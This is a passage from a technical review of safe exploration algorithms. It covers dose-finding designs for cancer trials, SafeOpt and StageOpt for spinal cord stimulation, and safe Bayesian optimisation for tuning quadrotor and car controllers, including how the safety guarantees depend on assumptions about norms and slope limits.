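These averages suggest that continual reassessment gives fewer patients too high a dose, but six trials are weak evidence. Investigators also chose the designs themselves, so the drugs may have differed between designs. Le Tourneau and colleagues suspect that investigators escalate more aggressively when animal studies show a wide gap between effective and toxic doses. In a few trials, investigators later lowered the maximum tolerated dose because of late side effects, which moved earlier patients into the "above" group.

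The comparison also relies on each trial's own estimate of the maximum tolerated dose. If the 3+3 rule recommends too low a dose, as it often does in the calculation above, patients who received a tolerable dose count as overdosed. Simulations avoid this problem because the true rates are known. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) cites simulations in which the 3+3 rule overdosed more patients than model-based designs did, and also underdosed more.

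The 3+3 rule is still the dominant design. Li and colleagues found that about 74% of the trials in their review used it, while about 10% used model-based designs, up from 1.6% in an earlier review of trials from 1991 to 2006. Love and colleagues surveyed 79 clinicians, statisticians and other researchers about the barriers to using model-based designs. The most common were a lack of training (57%), lead investigators' preference for 3+3 (53%) and limited resources for designing a study before it has funding (50%). Some clinicians find the models opaque, and many regard 3+3 as the conservative choice.

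### Bandit designs that restrict each dose

Several researchers have treated dose-finding as a multi-armed bandit, with each dose as an arm. In *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) use Thompson sampling, which chooses each dose at random with a probability equal to its current chance of being the maximum tolerated dose. Since this can lead to very high doses early on, one version chooses only from an admissible set. A dose is in the set if it meets two conditions:

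- The trial has already tested it, or it is the lowest untested dose.
- The probability that it is more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose is at most 80%.

Both conditions apply to each dose separately. Testing a mild dose can make the next one admissible, since that is then the lowest untested dose, but the low risk of mild doses never offsets a higher risk at a later one. The 80% limit is much looser than the 25% that overdose control often uses, so the ban on skipping doses may provide much of the protection.

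Aziz and colleagues simulated 36-patient trials with a target toxicity rate of 30%. In one scenario, the six doses had toxicity rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 47% and 53%.

| Design | Patients below the target | Patients above the target | Trials that recommended the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling that treats doses as unrelated | 36% | 45% | 23% |
| Continual reassessment | 38% | 32% | 42% |
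| Thompson sampling with an admissible set | 56% | 16% | 42% |

Methods that ignore the order of the doses perform badly on both safety and accuracy, because a toxicity at one dose doesn't change their estimates for higher doses. Restricting doses to the admissible set halves the share of patients dosed above the target compared with continual reassessment, and is just as likely to recommend the right dose. However, more than half of all patients then receive a dose below the target.

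### Bandit designs that limit the average

Shen and colleagues' algorithm, SEEDA, is designed to make the treatment effective for as many patients in the trial as possible. It must also, with high probability, keep the average toxicity across the trial below the target rate. It begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic. It then repeatedly estimates how toxic the doses are, forms a set of admissible doses, and chooses the one with the most promising efficacy.

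Shen and colleagues' admissible set contains every dose whose lowest plausible toxicity is within the limit, although they describe it as containing doses that satisfy the toxicity constraint with high confidence. Their formula adds a margin to a parameter, and increasing that parameter lowers the estimated toxicity. The result is the optimistic set from the earlier sections. It rarely excludes a safe dose, but it reliably excludes unsafe ones only after enough patients have received treatment.

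They prove that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a constant, however long the trial runs. All doses share one parameter, so results at safe doses help to rule out unsafe ones. But in a small trial, the constant can be too large for this guarantee to be useful. One term of the constant is the number of unsafe doses divided by 2ε², where ε is a small number that depends on how hard it is to tell safe doses from unsafe ones. With two unsafe doses and ε = 0.1, this term alone is 100 patients.

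In one of their simulations, the average toxicity rate stayed well within the limit even though many patients got unsafe doses. The simulation had 900 patients, a limit of 35% and six doses with toxicity rates of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. SEEDA gave about 17% of patients, or roughly 155 people, one of the two unsafe doses, but the average toxicity rate across all patients was about 20%.

SDF-Bayes, the method of Lee and colleagues, also limits the average. It searches for the maximum tolerated combination of two drugs and requires that, with 95% probability, the share of patients with toxicities in the whole trial is at most 35%. This consists of a 30% target and a margin of 5 points. For each new patient, the algorithm has four steps:

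1. Find the combination most likely to be the maximum tolerated one.
2. Calculate a residual, which is 0.35 for every patient so far, including the new one, minus cautious estimates of the toxicity rates that earlier patients faced.
3. If the cautious estimate for the chosen combination is no more than the residual, give it.
4. Otherwise, choose the most promising combination with a cautious estimate of at most 30%.

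The residual carries unused toxicity allowance over to later patients. Suppose ten patients have received a combination with an estimated toxicity rate of 10%. They have used 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 of the allowance. The allowance for eleven patients is 11 × 0.35 = 3.85, so the residual for the next patient is 2.85. A toxicity rate cannot exceed 1, so this residual rules out no combination. The residual already passes 1 after three patients at the 10% combination. If the ten patients after the first ten received a combination with a 60% rate, the average over all twenty would be exactly 35%.

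SDF-Bayes would not normally choose such a toxic combination, because it looks for one with a toxicity rate near 30%. The residual would allow the dose, so protection depends on the accuracy of the algorithm's estimates. In simulated trials of 60 patients, SDF-Bayes kept average toxicity within the limit as often as required in all five datasets, and it recommended the wrong combination less often than the rival methods that also met the limit. A version without the residual rule exceeded the limit in 15% to 46% of runs in four of the datasets, so the rule does restrain the algorithm. Lee and colleagues attribute the accuracy of SDF-Bayes to testing more often near the boundary between safe and unsafe doses.

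An average over the whole trial can also hide harm to one group. Lee and colleagues simulated two groups of patients, one more sensitive to the drugs. One combination had a toxicity rate of 45% in the sensitive group and 15% in the other, which averages to the 30% target. When SDF-Bayes treated everyone as one population, the whole trial exceeded the limit in 0.4% of runs, but the sensitive group exceeded it in 73%. With separate models and limits for the two groups, and equal recruitment from each, the sensitive group exceeded its limit in 3% of runs.

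### Trading risk between patients

With a running residual, the risk a patient may face depends on who enrolled earlier. Two patients with the same disease could face different limits because one enrolled after ten patients on mild doses and the other after ten on strong doses. The patients on mild doses gain little, since their doses may have been too low to treat their cancer, and the trial then uses their low toxicity to justify a higher risk for someone else.

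A patient deciding whether to consent to a dose would want to know the risk of that dose, and the average risk for the trial would be little help. A defender of averaging could reply that if patients enrol in random order, each of them faces the average risk at the start, because nobody knows in advance who will get the risky dose. But by the time doctors choose a patient's dose, they know if it is riskier than the average.

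A stronger defence is that too much caution also harms patients, many of whom have no other treatment left and hope to benefit from the trial. Burnett and colleagues warn that slower escalation may leave more patients on doses too low to work, as happened in the simulation by Aziz and colleagues. According to Liao and colleagues, most responses to cancer drugs occur between 80% and 120% of the maximum tolerated dose, so recommending too low a dose can also make later trials fail.

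This is a good reason to let patients take substantial risks, but it does not require trading one patient's risk against another's. If a higher risk is worthwhile for someone with advanced cancer, the investigators can raise the limit for every patient. Some trials with overdose control start with a strict limit and relax it as data accumulate. The permitted risk then changes during the trial because the doctors know more about the drug.

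The case for high doses is also weaker when a drug's benefit levels off before its toxicity becomes unacceptable, as can happen with targeted drugs. In the 900-patient simulation by Shen and colleagues, the doses with toxicity rates of 15%, 20%, 45% and 60% all worked for 60% of patients, so going above the dose with 15% toxicity only added harm. In guidance finalised in August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration advises developers of cancer drugs to compare several doses instead of simply taking the maximum tolerated dose into later trials.

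## Spinal cord stimulation: growing a safe region from known settings

Surgeons can implant an array of electrodes over the spinal cord of a person with paralysis, and electrical pulses from the array can help some patients move again. *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* describes a young man who could stand and take steps, with support for his body weight, but only while the device was on.

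The effect of stimulation depends on which electrodes carry current. If each of 16 electrodes can be positive, negative or off, there are 3^16 patterns, or about 43 million, not counting the choices of frequency and strength. Some of these patterns are harmful. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong place in the nervous system can cause seizures or disturb movement and thinking, and the limits differ between patients.

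Therapists therefore have to find each patient's safe patterns by testing them on that patient. Each round tests one pattern, so the same person may go through hundreds of rounds. Unlike drug doses, electrode patterns have no natural order, since moving current from one electrode to the next could make the effect better or worse. The search relies instead on the assumption that similar patterns have similar effects.

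*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm, which is built on this assumption. SafeOpt starts from a safe seed and tests only settings it can show are safe with high probability. Each setting has an unknown safety value, which must be at least a threshold h. Higher values are safer, so g in the earlier sections is h minus the safety value.

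### Estimates with margins of error

SafeOpt models the safety value with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every setting, tested or not. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. The correlation is high for neighbouring settings and close to zero for distant ones, so a measurement mainly changes the estimates for nearby settings.

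Suppose the stimulator has a single dial. Before any test, the model's estimate of the safety value is 0 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two settings at distance d is exp(−d²/2). A therapist tests setting 0 and measures a safety value of 0.81, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At distance d from the tested setting, the estimate is now 0.80 × exp(−d²/2) and the variance is 1 − 0.99 × exp(−d²). The range in the table extends two standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

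| Distance from the tested setting | Estimate | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | −0.25 to 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.80 | −1.11 to 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.99 | −1.87 to 2.09 |

At distance 2, the model's prediction is almost as uncertain as it was before the test. With more measurements, the calculation uses matrices but follows the same principle. SafeOpt intersects each setting's new range with its earlier ones, so a range can shrink but never widen.

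### Certifying untested settings

As with the overheating machine in the first section, a limit L on how fast the safety value can change lets the learner certify that settings are safe before trying them. In the example, the safety value at setting 0 is at least 0.6. If the threshold is 0 and L is 2 per unit, the value at distance d from setting 0 is at least 0.6 − 2d, so every setting within 0.3 is safe to try.

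Testing the newly certified settings can certify more. Suppose that tests are exact and the true safety value at setting x is 0.6 − x, so settings up to 0.6 are safe. The first test, at 0, certifies settings up to 0.3. A test at 0.3 gives a value of 0.3, which certifies another 0.15, up to 0.45. The next test, at 0.45, extends the limit to 0.525. Each test halves the remaining distance to 0.6, so the learner can get arbitrarily close without crossing it. If the learner can only determine each value to within 0.05, it has to subtract 0.05 from the value before each step, and it approaches 0.55 instead.

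A larger L makes every step shorter. With L = 4, the first test would certify settings only up to 0.15. Since L is hard to estimate, Sui and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't use it and instead certifies a setting whenever the bottom of that setting's own range is above the threshold. In the one-dial example, this version would certify settings up to about 0.37 after the first measurement.

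### One round of SafeOpt

In the original algorithm, one function measures both safety and benefit, so the best setting is the one with the highest safety value. Each round has five steps:

1. Update every setting's range with the latest measurement.
2. Compute the safe set by adding every setting that the bottom of some safe setting's range now certifies.
3. Find the expanders, which are the safe settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true value were at the top of their range.
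4. Find the candidates for the best setting. A safe setting is a candidate if the top of its range is at least as high as the highest bottom of any safe setting's range.
5. Test the expander or candidate with the widest range.

The table shows one such round on a dial with steps of 0.1, again with a threshold of 0 and L = 2. Settings 0 to 0.4 are in the safe set, and 0.5 is the nearest setting outside it.

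| Setting | Range | Width | Could certify 0.5 | Could be the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | No | No |
| 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.35 | Yes | No |

SafeOpt tests 0.4, which has the widest range. This setting cannot be the best, because its value is at most 0.50 and the value at 0.1 is at least 0.60. But if the test raises the bottom of its range from 0.15 to 0.20, the learner can move on to 0.5, and there may be better settings beyond that.

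A simpler rule always tests the safe setting with the highest top, here 0.1. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with this rule on 100 random functions. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have shown that better settings were safe. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable setting.

They also simulated both rules on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. Both safely explored a large part of the reachable set. An ordinary optimisation method with no safety rule soon chose unsafe configurations.

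### What SafeOpt guarantees

For a chosen failure probability δ and accuracy ε, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every setting that SafeOpt tests has a safety value of at least h, however long the run.
- After enough rounds, the setting it recommends has a value within ε of the best in the reachable set.

The reachable set contains every setting that a learner could certify by repeating the expansion step from the seed, if it could determine each setting's safety value to within ε. If the true value at setting x is 0.6 − x and ε = 0.05, the set runs from 0 to 0.55. The guarantee covers each setting's underlying safety value, not the noisy outcome of each trial.

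The proof assumes a finite number of settings, a safe seed, bounded noise, and a safety function that never changes faster than L. The function's norm, which measures its size and roughness under the kernel, must also be below a known number B. If these assumptions are wrong, SafeOpt may certify a harmful setting.

The theorem also needs ranges much wider than two standard deviations. In round t they extend √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)) standard deviations either side of the estimate, where γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about the function. For the dial with noise of 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is more than 100 standard deviations, so the first measurement would certify no settings beyond the seed. With 100 reachable settings and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a good recommendation only after more than 700 million rounds. Its proof that SafeOpt eventually succeeds is therefore not a useful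 guarantee for a few hundred trials on a patient.

### Safe regions that the seed cannot reach

The best reachable setting may be much worse than the best safe setting overall. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, demonstrates SafeOpt on a problem with safe regions from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, where the best setting is 14. From a seed in the lower region, SafeOpt finds the best setting in that region but never reaches 14. It could have found 14 if the seed had included a setting nearby.

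On a single dial, SafeOpt cannot jump over an unsafe stretch, however much data it collects. If the safety value changes by at most L per unit, then a setting at distance d from an unsafe one can be at most L × d above the threshold. SafeOpt can use that setting to certify others only within a distance of this margin divided by L, which always ends before the unsafe setting. With several dials, it may be able to go around the unsafe stretch if a path of safe settings has enough margin along the way.

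A learner that may break the limit a few times can cross the gap. Suppose it moves up from 9 in steps of 1, breaks the limit at 10, 11 and 12, then finds that 13 is safe and 14 is better still. If 14 earns 0.5 more per round than the best setting in the lower region, a learner that stays there loses at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The learner that crossed breaks the limit only three times, which a long-run constraint allows.

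Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens at 10, 11 and 12. Many patients would probably accept a few uncomfortable trials if these let them stand, but they might not accept a seizure. There is also no guarantee that a second safe region exists, so the learner may cause the violations without finding one.

Later methods still have this limitation if they test only settings they can certify as safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) guarantees only the best setting reachable from the seed. *GoSafe* (2021) finds separate safe regions for robots by trying uncertain settings. If necessary, it interrupts an experiment with a backup controller known to be safe from the robot's current state. This requires a warning before the harm occurs, which a painful pulse may not give.

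### Expansion first, optimisation second

In medicine, safety and benefit usually differ. A stimulation pattern can be comfortable but useless, or effective but painful. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced StageOpt, an algorithm that models each with its own Gaussian process. StageOpt allows several safety functions, each with its own threshold, and a setting must meet every threshold.

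*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* also extends SafeOpt to several constraints, but still mixes expanding the safe region with optimisation. The learner therefore has to compare uncertainties about different quantities to choose the next test. If one quantity is a temperature and the other a gripping force, it is unclear which uncertainty is larger.

StageOpt avoids the comparison by dividing the run into two stages. In the first, it computes the safe set and the expanders as SafeOpt does, and always tests the most uncertain expander, regardless of benefit. This stage ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if it has estimated the safety values of all the expanders to within a chosen accuracy. In the second, StageOpt runs an ordinary optimisation method inside the safe set, typically testing the setting with the highest plausible benefit.

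The table above shows how this changes the second stage. Suppose the ranges also describe benefit, and no further expansion is possible. SafeOpt would then test 0.2, the more uncertain of the two candidates, while StageOpt would test 0.1, whose benefit could be as high as 0.75.

The division also makes the trials easier to run. In the first stage, therapists need only ask the patient whether a pattern is comfortable, without measuring how well it works. In the second, they can use a method that learns from comparisons, such as whether a pattern worked better than the previous one, which helps when benefits are hard to score. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (2017) had already used comparisons to choose spinal stimulation for paraplegic patients, and reported results no worse than those of specialised physicians.

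StageOpt may spend many early trials certifying patterns that turn out to have no benefit. In simulations of 100 rounds, in which the first stage could take up to 80, Sui and colleagues still found that StageOpt's safe region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and that it reached good settings sooner.

They also tried constrained expected improvement, which limits the chance of a violation in each test separately. To keep the risk for the whole run at 10%, they used Boole's inequality and allowed each of the 100 tests a risk of 0.1%. The method then explored so cautiously that it failed to find the best setting.

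The guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's. With high probability, every test in the first stage is safe, and the learner certifies as safe every setting it can reach from the seed, up to the chosen accuracy. The second stage then finds a nearly optimal setting within the certified region.

### Ten weeks with one patient

In 2018 Sui and colleagues reported a test of StageOpt that aimed to improve grip in one tetraplegic patient, who had little or no use of all four limbs. The patient took part in 564 trials over 10 weeks, using a 32-channel electrode. The algorithm chose the electrode patterns and estimated their benefit from comparisons. For each pattern, the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths.

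StageOpt did not choose any unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400 iterations, the smoothed benefit of its patterns exceeded that of the physicians' best choice.

A pattern counted as safe if its score was above a threshold. The paper does not explain how the researchers scored safety, who gave the scores, or where they set the threshold, so it is hard to know how much discomfort a "safe" pattern could cause. The definition matters because it varies between experiments. In the earlier rat data, a configuration was safe if the muscle response was strong enough. A later simulation of human leg muscles, in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, used nearly the opposite rule, counting a configuration as safe if no muscle responded too strongly.

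If the trials had been independent, 564 without a violation would imply, with 95% confidence, that the risk per trial for this patient was below about 0.5%. They were not independent, because StageOpt chose each pattern using earlier results. The result is also weak evidence about other patients. At the same confidence level, one patient with no unsafe pattern is compatible with up to 95% of patients experiencing one. It would take 59 such patients to show that the proportion is below 5%.

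The comparison with the physicians has another weakness. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response to each pattern stays the same, but someone who practises gripping for 10 weeks may improve. The study compared later trials with a single fixed value for the physicians' best choice, so any such improvement would make the algorithm look better. Other research on spinal stimulation has the same problem. *Clinical applications of invasive spinal cord stimulation in neurological disorders*, a review from August 2026, notes that several influential studies had only one to four participants and combined stimulation with intensive rehabilitation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of stimulation.

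The experiment shows that a person can go through a long search of this kind without an unsafe trial and that the search can find useful patterns, but not how often either would happen.

### An optimistic rule in the clinic

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* tested a less cautious algorithm, HDSafeBO, on a paraplegic patient. SafeOpt works poorly when there are many parameters, because few of the settings it considers are close enough together for it to use one safe setting to certify another. In a simulation with 1,000 parameters, SafeOpt never moved beyond its starting points.

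HDSafeBO first compresses the parameters into fewer variables. It then searches near the best safe setting found so far and allows any setting there whose range reaches above the threshold. This is the optimistic set from the earlier sections, restricted to a neighbourhood. The algorithm can therefore move into a separate safe region if one is close enough. Its theorem bounds expected positive-part violation, and the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds when the function is smooth enough.

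The algorithm also has a very weak safety guarantee for each test. If a setting's range extends two standard deviations above the estimate and just reaches the threshold, the setting has only a 2.3% chance of being safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* reports using two standard deviations in its experiments, so the theorem guarantees only that each test has at least a 2.3% chance of being safe. To guarantee more than 50%, the algorithm would need a cautious rule based on the bottom of the range.

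The clinical test went far better than that: the patient and the therapists rated three of the algorithm's 441 recommendations unsafe. The researchers began with 132 trials of patterns that therapists commonly use, then ran 504 more over a month. The algorithm recommended 441 of these, and the therapist chose the rest. Each trial delivered 800 milliseconds of stimulation, after which the patient and the therapists scored its safety. The three unsafe recommendations caused large leg movements, but no pain or physical damage.

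| | StageOpt | HDSafeBO |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One, tetraplegic | One, paraplegic |
| Goal | Better grip | Activating chosen leg muscles without activating others |
| Which settings the algorithm may test | Those it can certify as safe | Nearby ones that might be safe |
| Unsafe patterns | None in 564 trials | 3 of 441 recommendations |
| Benefit | Passed the physicians' best choice after about 400 iterations | Better control of 7 of 8 target muscles than at baseline |

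Precautions outside the optimistic rule probably did much to keep the number of unsafe recommendations low. The researchers allowed only patterns consistent with clinical experience, and the initial trials gave the algorithm data on typical treatments. In the simulation with 1,000 parameters, which lacked these precautions, only 81% of the tested settings were safe. The researchers warn that HDSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

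The two clinical tests don't show that the cautious rule is safer in practice either. All three unsafe patterns were among HDSafeBO's recommendations, but that would happen about 8% of the time even if every trial in both tests carried the same risk. The tests also differed in their patients, tasks and safety scores.

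## Tuning robot controllers: when the safety guarantee rests on unverified assumptions

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Its controller turns measurements of position and speed into commands to tilt, and a few numbers called gains determine how strongly it reacts. Engineers usually tune the gains by hand in test flights, where a bad choice can make the quadrotor unstable and crash it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) automated the tuning with SafeOpt, the algorithm from the previous section. This was SafeOpt's first use on a real robot.

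In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre. SafeOpt chose two gains, one for position errors and one for speed, from a grid of 10,000 combinations. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash. The safe seed, the controller SafeOpt started from, kept the drone stable but responded poorly. Each flight was scored on the drone's position error, speed, tilt and control effort. A pair of gains counted as safe if its score was above a threshold, which the researchers meant to set slightly below the starting controller's score. (Their printed formula puts the starting controller just below the threshold, apparently because of a sign error.) They expected the threshold to exclude crashes too, since an unstable controller normally scores much worse over a long enough flight.

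None of the 30 flights scored below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the version of SafeOpt that needs no known limit on how fast the score can change, with ranges of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Safety therefore depended on the Gaussian process, whose settings the researchers chose by judgement before the first flight. For example, they assumed that scores change quickly. Under their kernel, a change of 0.05 in one gain lowers the correlation between the old and new scores to 48%, and a change of 0.1 lowers it to 14%. This assumption is cautious because each flight then provides little information about other gains.

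### A crash that the constraint missed

The later journal version, *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, describes experiments with a more sophisticated controller. The controller had two parameters: a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone tries to correct errors, and a damping ratio. The score now measured only how closely the drone followed its target position. With a limit on this score alone, SafeOpt moved to short time constants, which made the drone fly aggressively and amplified sensor noise. The researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

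They then limited how fast the drone could rotate to 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. This left little room, since the drone could hardly complete the manoeuvre if it stayed below 0.4 radians per second. SafeOpt explored without a violation. It also tuned the drone to fly circles of one metre radius at 1 metre per second, then used those results to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second.

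A wider margin of error would probably not have prevented the crash, because the score rewarded aggressive flying. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the quantities that engineers choose to constrain, so if they leave out a hazard, the algorithm can satisfy every constraint and still destroy the robot.

### How the norm bound sets the margin of error

Even with the right constraint, SafeOpt is reliable only if the ranges it predicts contain the function's true values. The theory guarantees this only if the assumed bound on the function's norm (its size and roughness under the kernel) is correct.

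If the kernel has the bell shape from the previous section, with a peak of 1, a function that is a single bump of the same width has a norm equal to its height, so a bump 3 units high has a norm of 3. A function made of nine such bumps, each 1 unit high and far apart, also has a norm of 3, because their squared norms add up. So a function can have a large norm without ever taking a large value. The norm also depends on the kernel's width. If the true function is a bump less than about 70% as wide as the kernel, its norm under that kernel is infinite, and no finite bound is correct.

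Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula for how many standard deviations a range must extend on either side of the estimate. If the model's noise level is correct, the number is

B + √(2I + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where B is the bound on the norm, δ is the allowed probability of failure over the whole run, and I is the information gained from the measurements so far. Each extra unit of norm therefore adds a full standard deviation on both sides.

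For the stimulator dial from the previous section, I is about 2.3 after one measurement of 0.81 at setting 0, with noise of 0.1. The table shows how far SafeOpt could then move along the dial with δ at 1% and no limit on the rate of change.

| Assumption | Standard deviations on either side | Settings certified |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2 | Up to 0.37 |
| Norm at most 1 | 4.7 | Up to 0.14 |
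| Norm at most 2 | 5.7 | Up to 0.10 |
| Norm at most 4 | 7.7 | Up to 0.03 |
| Norm at most 5 | 8.7 | None beyond the seed |

Setting B very large to be safe can therefore stop the learner from exploring at all, while setting it too small removes the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that lets an engineer derive a value for B from ordinary knowledge of a machine. Many of these descriptions require exact values of the function, which the learner does not have.

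### Violations under a wrong bound

To test whether a wrong bound causes violations in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10. They gave each function a safety threshold that made some settings safe and others unsafe. They then ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials in each run and fresh noise every time. Every version also had a correct limit on the function's rate of change. Those using a norm bound were set to allow at most a 1% chance of any violation in a run.

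| How the algorithm set its ranges | Runs with a violation, on average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never began exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

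Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the threshold to the function's maximum.

With the norm bound of 2.5, the average of 0.86% is within the 1% target, but the guarantee still does not hold, because it is meant to keep the risk low for every function that meets SafeOpt's assumptions. On the worst function, the algorithm broke the limit in more than 13 times as many runs as the target allows. An engineer has only one machine, and it could resemble that function.

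With the correct bound, there were no violations, but almost a third of runs never began exploring. Doubling the bound raised that share to more than two thirds. This helps explain why engineers prefer a fixed width, which let nearly all runs explore and gave better final performance.

A wrong kernel can also cause violations. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed that the function varied over distances four times longer than it did, some runs broke the limit even though the norm bound was correct for the original kernel. The size of the effect is unclear because their figures conflict. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function.

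These experiments show that wrong assumptions can lead to frequent violations, but not how often this happens on robots. The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of a norm of 10 and on how they generated the functions. A real controller may be easier or harder to model. The results also include only the number of violations, not their size, so some may have been tiny.

### Rules of thumb on real hardware

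Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on hardware, 16 of which involved safe exploration. In most practical applications, researchers fixed the width of the ranges at a value such as two or three standard deviations instead of using the formula. Stenger and colleagues warn that this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, though the resulting "cautious" behaviour may still be useful.

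According to *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, a constant confidence interval width roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. If the Gaussian process is right and the width is two standard deviations, a setting whose lower confidence bound is exactly at the safety threshold has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials at such settings would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. In practice, many trials are well inside the safe region, so the risk is lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how accurate the model is.

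A wider range cannot fully compensate for a poor model, because the standard deviation itself comes from the model. If the kernel assumes that the function changes more slowly than it really does, the standard deviation will be too small at untested settings. Wischnewski and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019 when they tuned a single parameter that scaled an autonomous racing car's maximum acceleration. Stenger and colleagues report that misjudged model settings led to safety violations.

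*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* keeps the model's settings fixed during the run, because the ranges might otherwise fail to contain the true function. SafeOpt chooses its own data, so it may test only a smooth part of the function, and settings updated from that data could imply that the rest is smooth too. Many later studies also keep the settings fixed. This avoids one source of error, but engineers must choose the right settings before they have any data. Stenger and colleagues call for a demonstration of how to do this on systems beyond small laboratory machines.

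### Assuming a limit on slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, which does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It needs a safe seed and two other pieces of information:

- L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance between settings.
- E, the largest possible error in a measurement.

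LoSBO certifies settings by the same slope rule as the original SafeOpt, but starts from the measurement minus E instead of the bottom of the model's range. In the dial example, suppose the measurement is 0.81, E is 0.2, L is 2 and the threshold is 0. The true value at the tested setting is then at least 0.61, so every setting within 0.61/2 = 0.305 of it is safe.

This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct, no matter how many trials the learner runs. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test, but a poor model can only slow the search. Engineers can therefore change the kernel or the width of the ranges during the run without affecting safety.

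In the simulations with 100 functions, LoSBO never broke the limit. It failed to begin exploring in 0.018% of runs, and its final performance of 90.9% was better than any SafeOpt version's in the table. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which an engineer cannot do for an unknown machine. They also have no proof that LoSBO eventually explores everything it can safely reach, and suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases.

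An incorrect L can cause harm in the first step. If the true value at setting 0 is 0.61 and falls by 3 per unit instead of the assumed 2, the value at setting 0.3 is −0.29. LoSBO would still certify setting 0.3 after a measurement of 0.81 at setting 0. Estimating L by experiment does not fully solve this problem, because the learner would need to test settings before knowing whether they are safe.

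The noise bound E can also be hard to choose. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it will occasionally exceed any finite E. Even a correct E can cause false alarms, because noise may push a measurement below the threshold when the setting is safe. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E if such alarms would be disruptive, for example by triggering an emergency stop. Their proof also allows noise bounds that differ between settings, or a limit on change that is not proportional to distance.

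An engineer can at least relate L and E to something physical. L describes how sensitive the machine is to its settings, and E describes the quality of its measurements. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating L from simulations or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much changes in the settings affect the results. The estimate still depends on the simulator being accurate enough, but it is easier to check than a norm.

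Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L and E, and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car. Each trial was one lap of a test track. The algorithm improved the controller without letting the car leave the track or break any other safety limit. In simulation, it performed about as well as the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt.

### Estimating the missing numbers from data

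Tokmak and colleagues have proposed estimating the norm during the run instead. But measurements alone can give only a lower bound on the norm. An exact measurement of 0.8 on the dial implies a norm of at least 0.8, but the function could also have a dip 5 units deep at a distance of 5, where the measurement gives almost no information. Its norm would then be about 5.1. Any upper estimate therefore needs an assumption that the untested part of the function resembles the tested part, or that the function comes from a known family. Such an assumption may be more reasonable than a guess at B, but a hidden hazard could still violate it.

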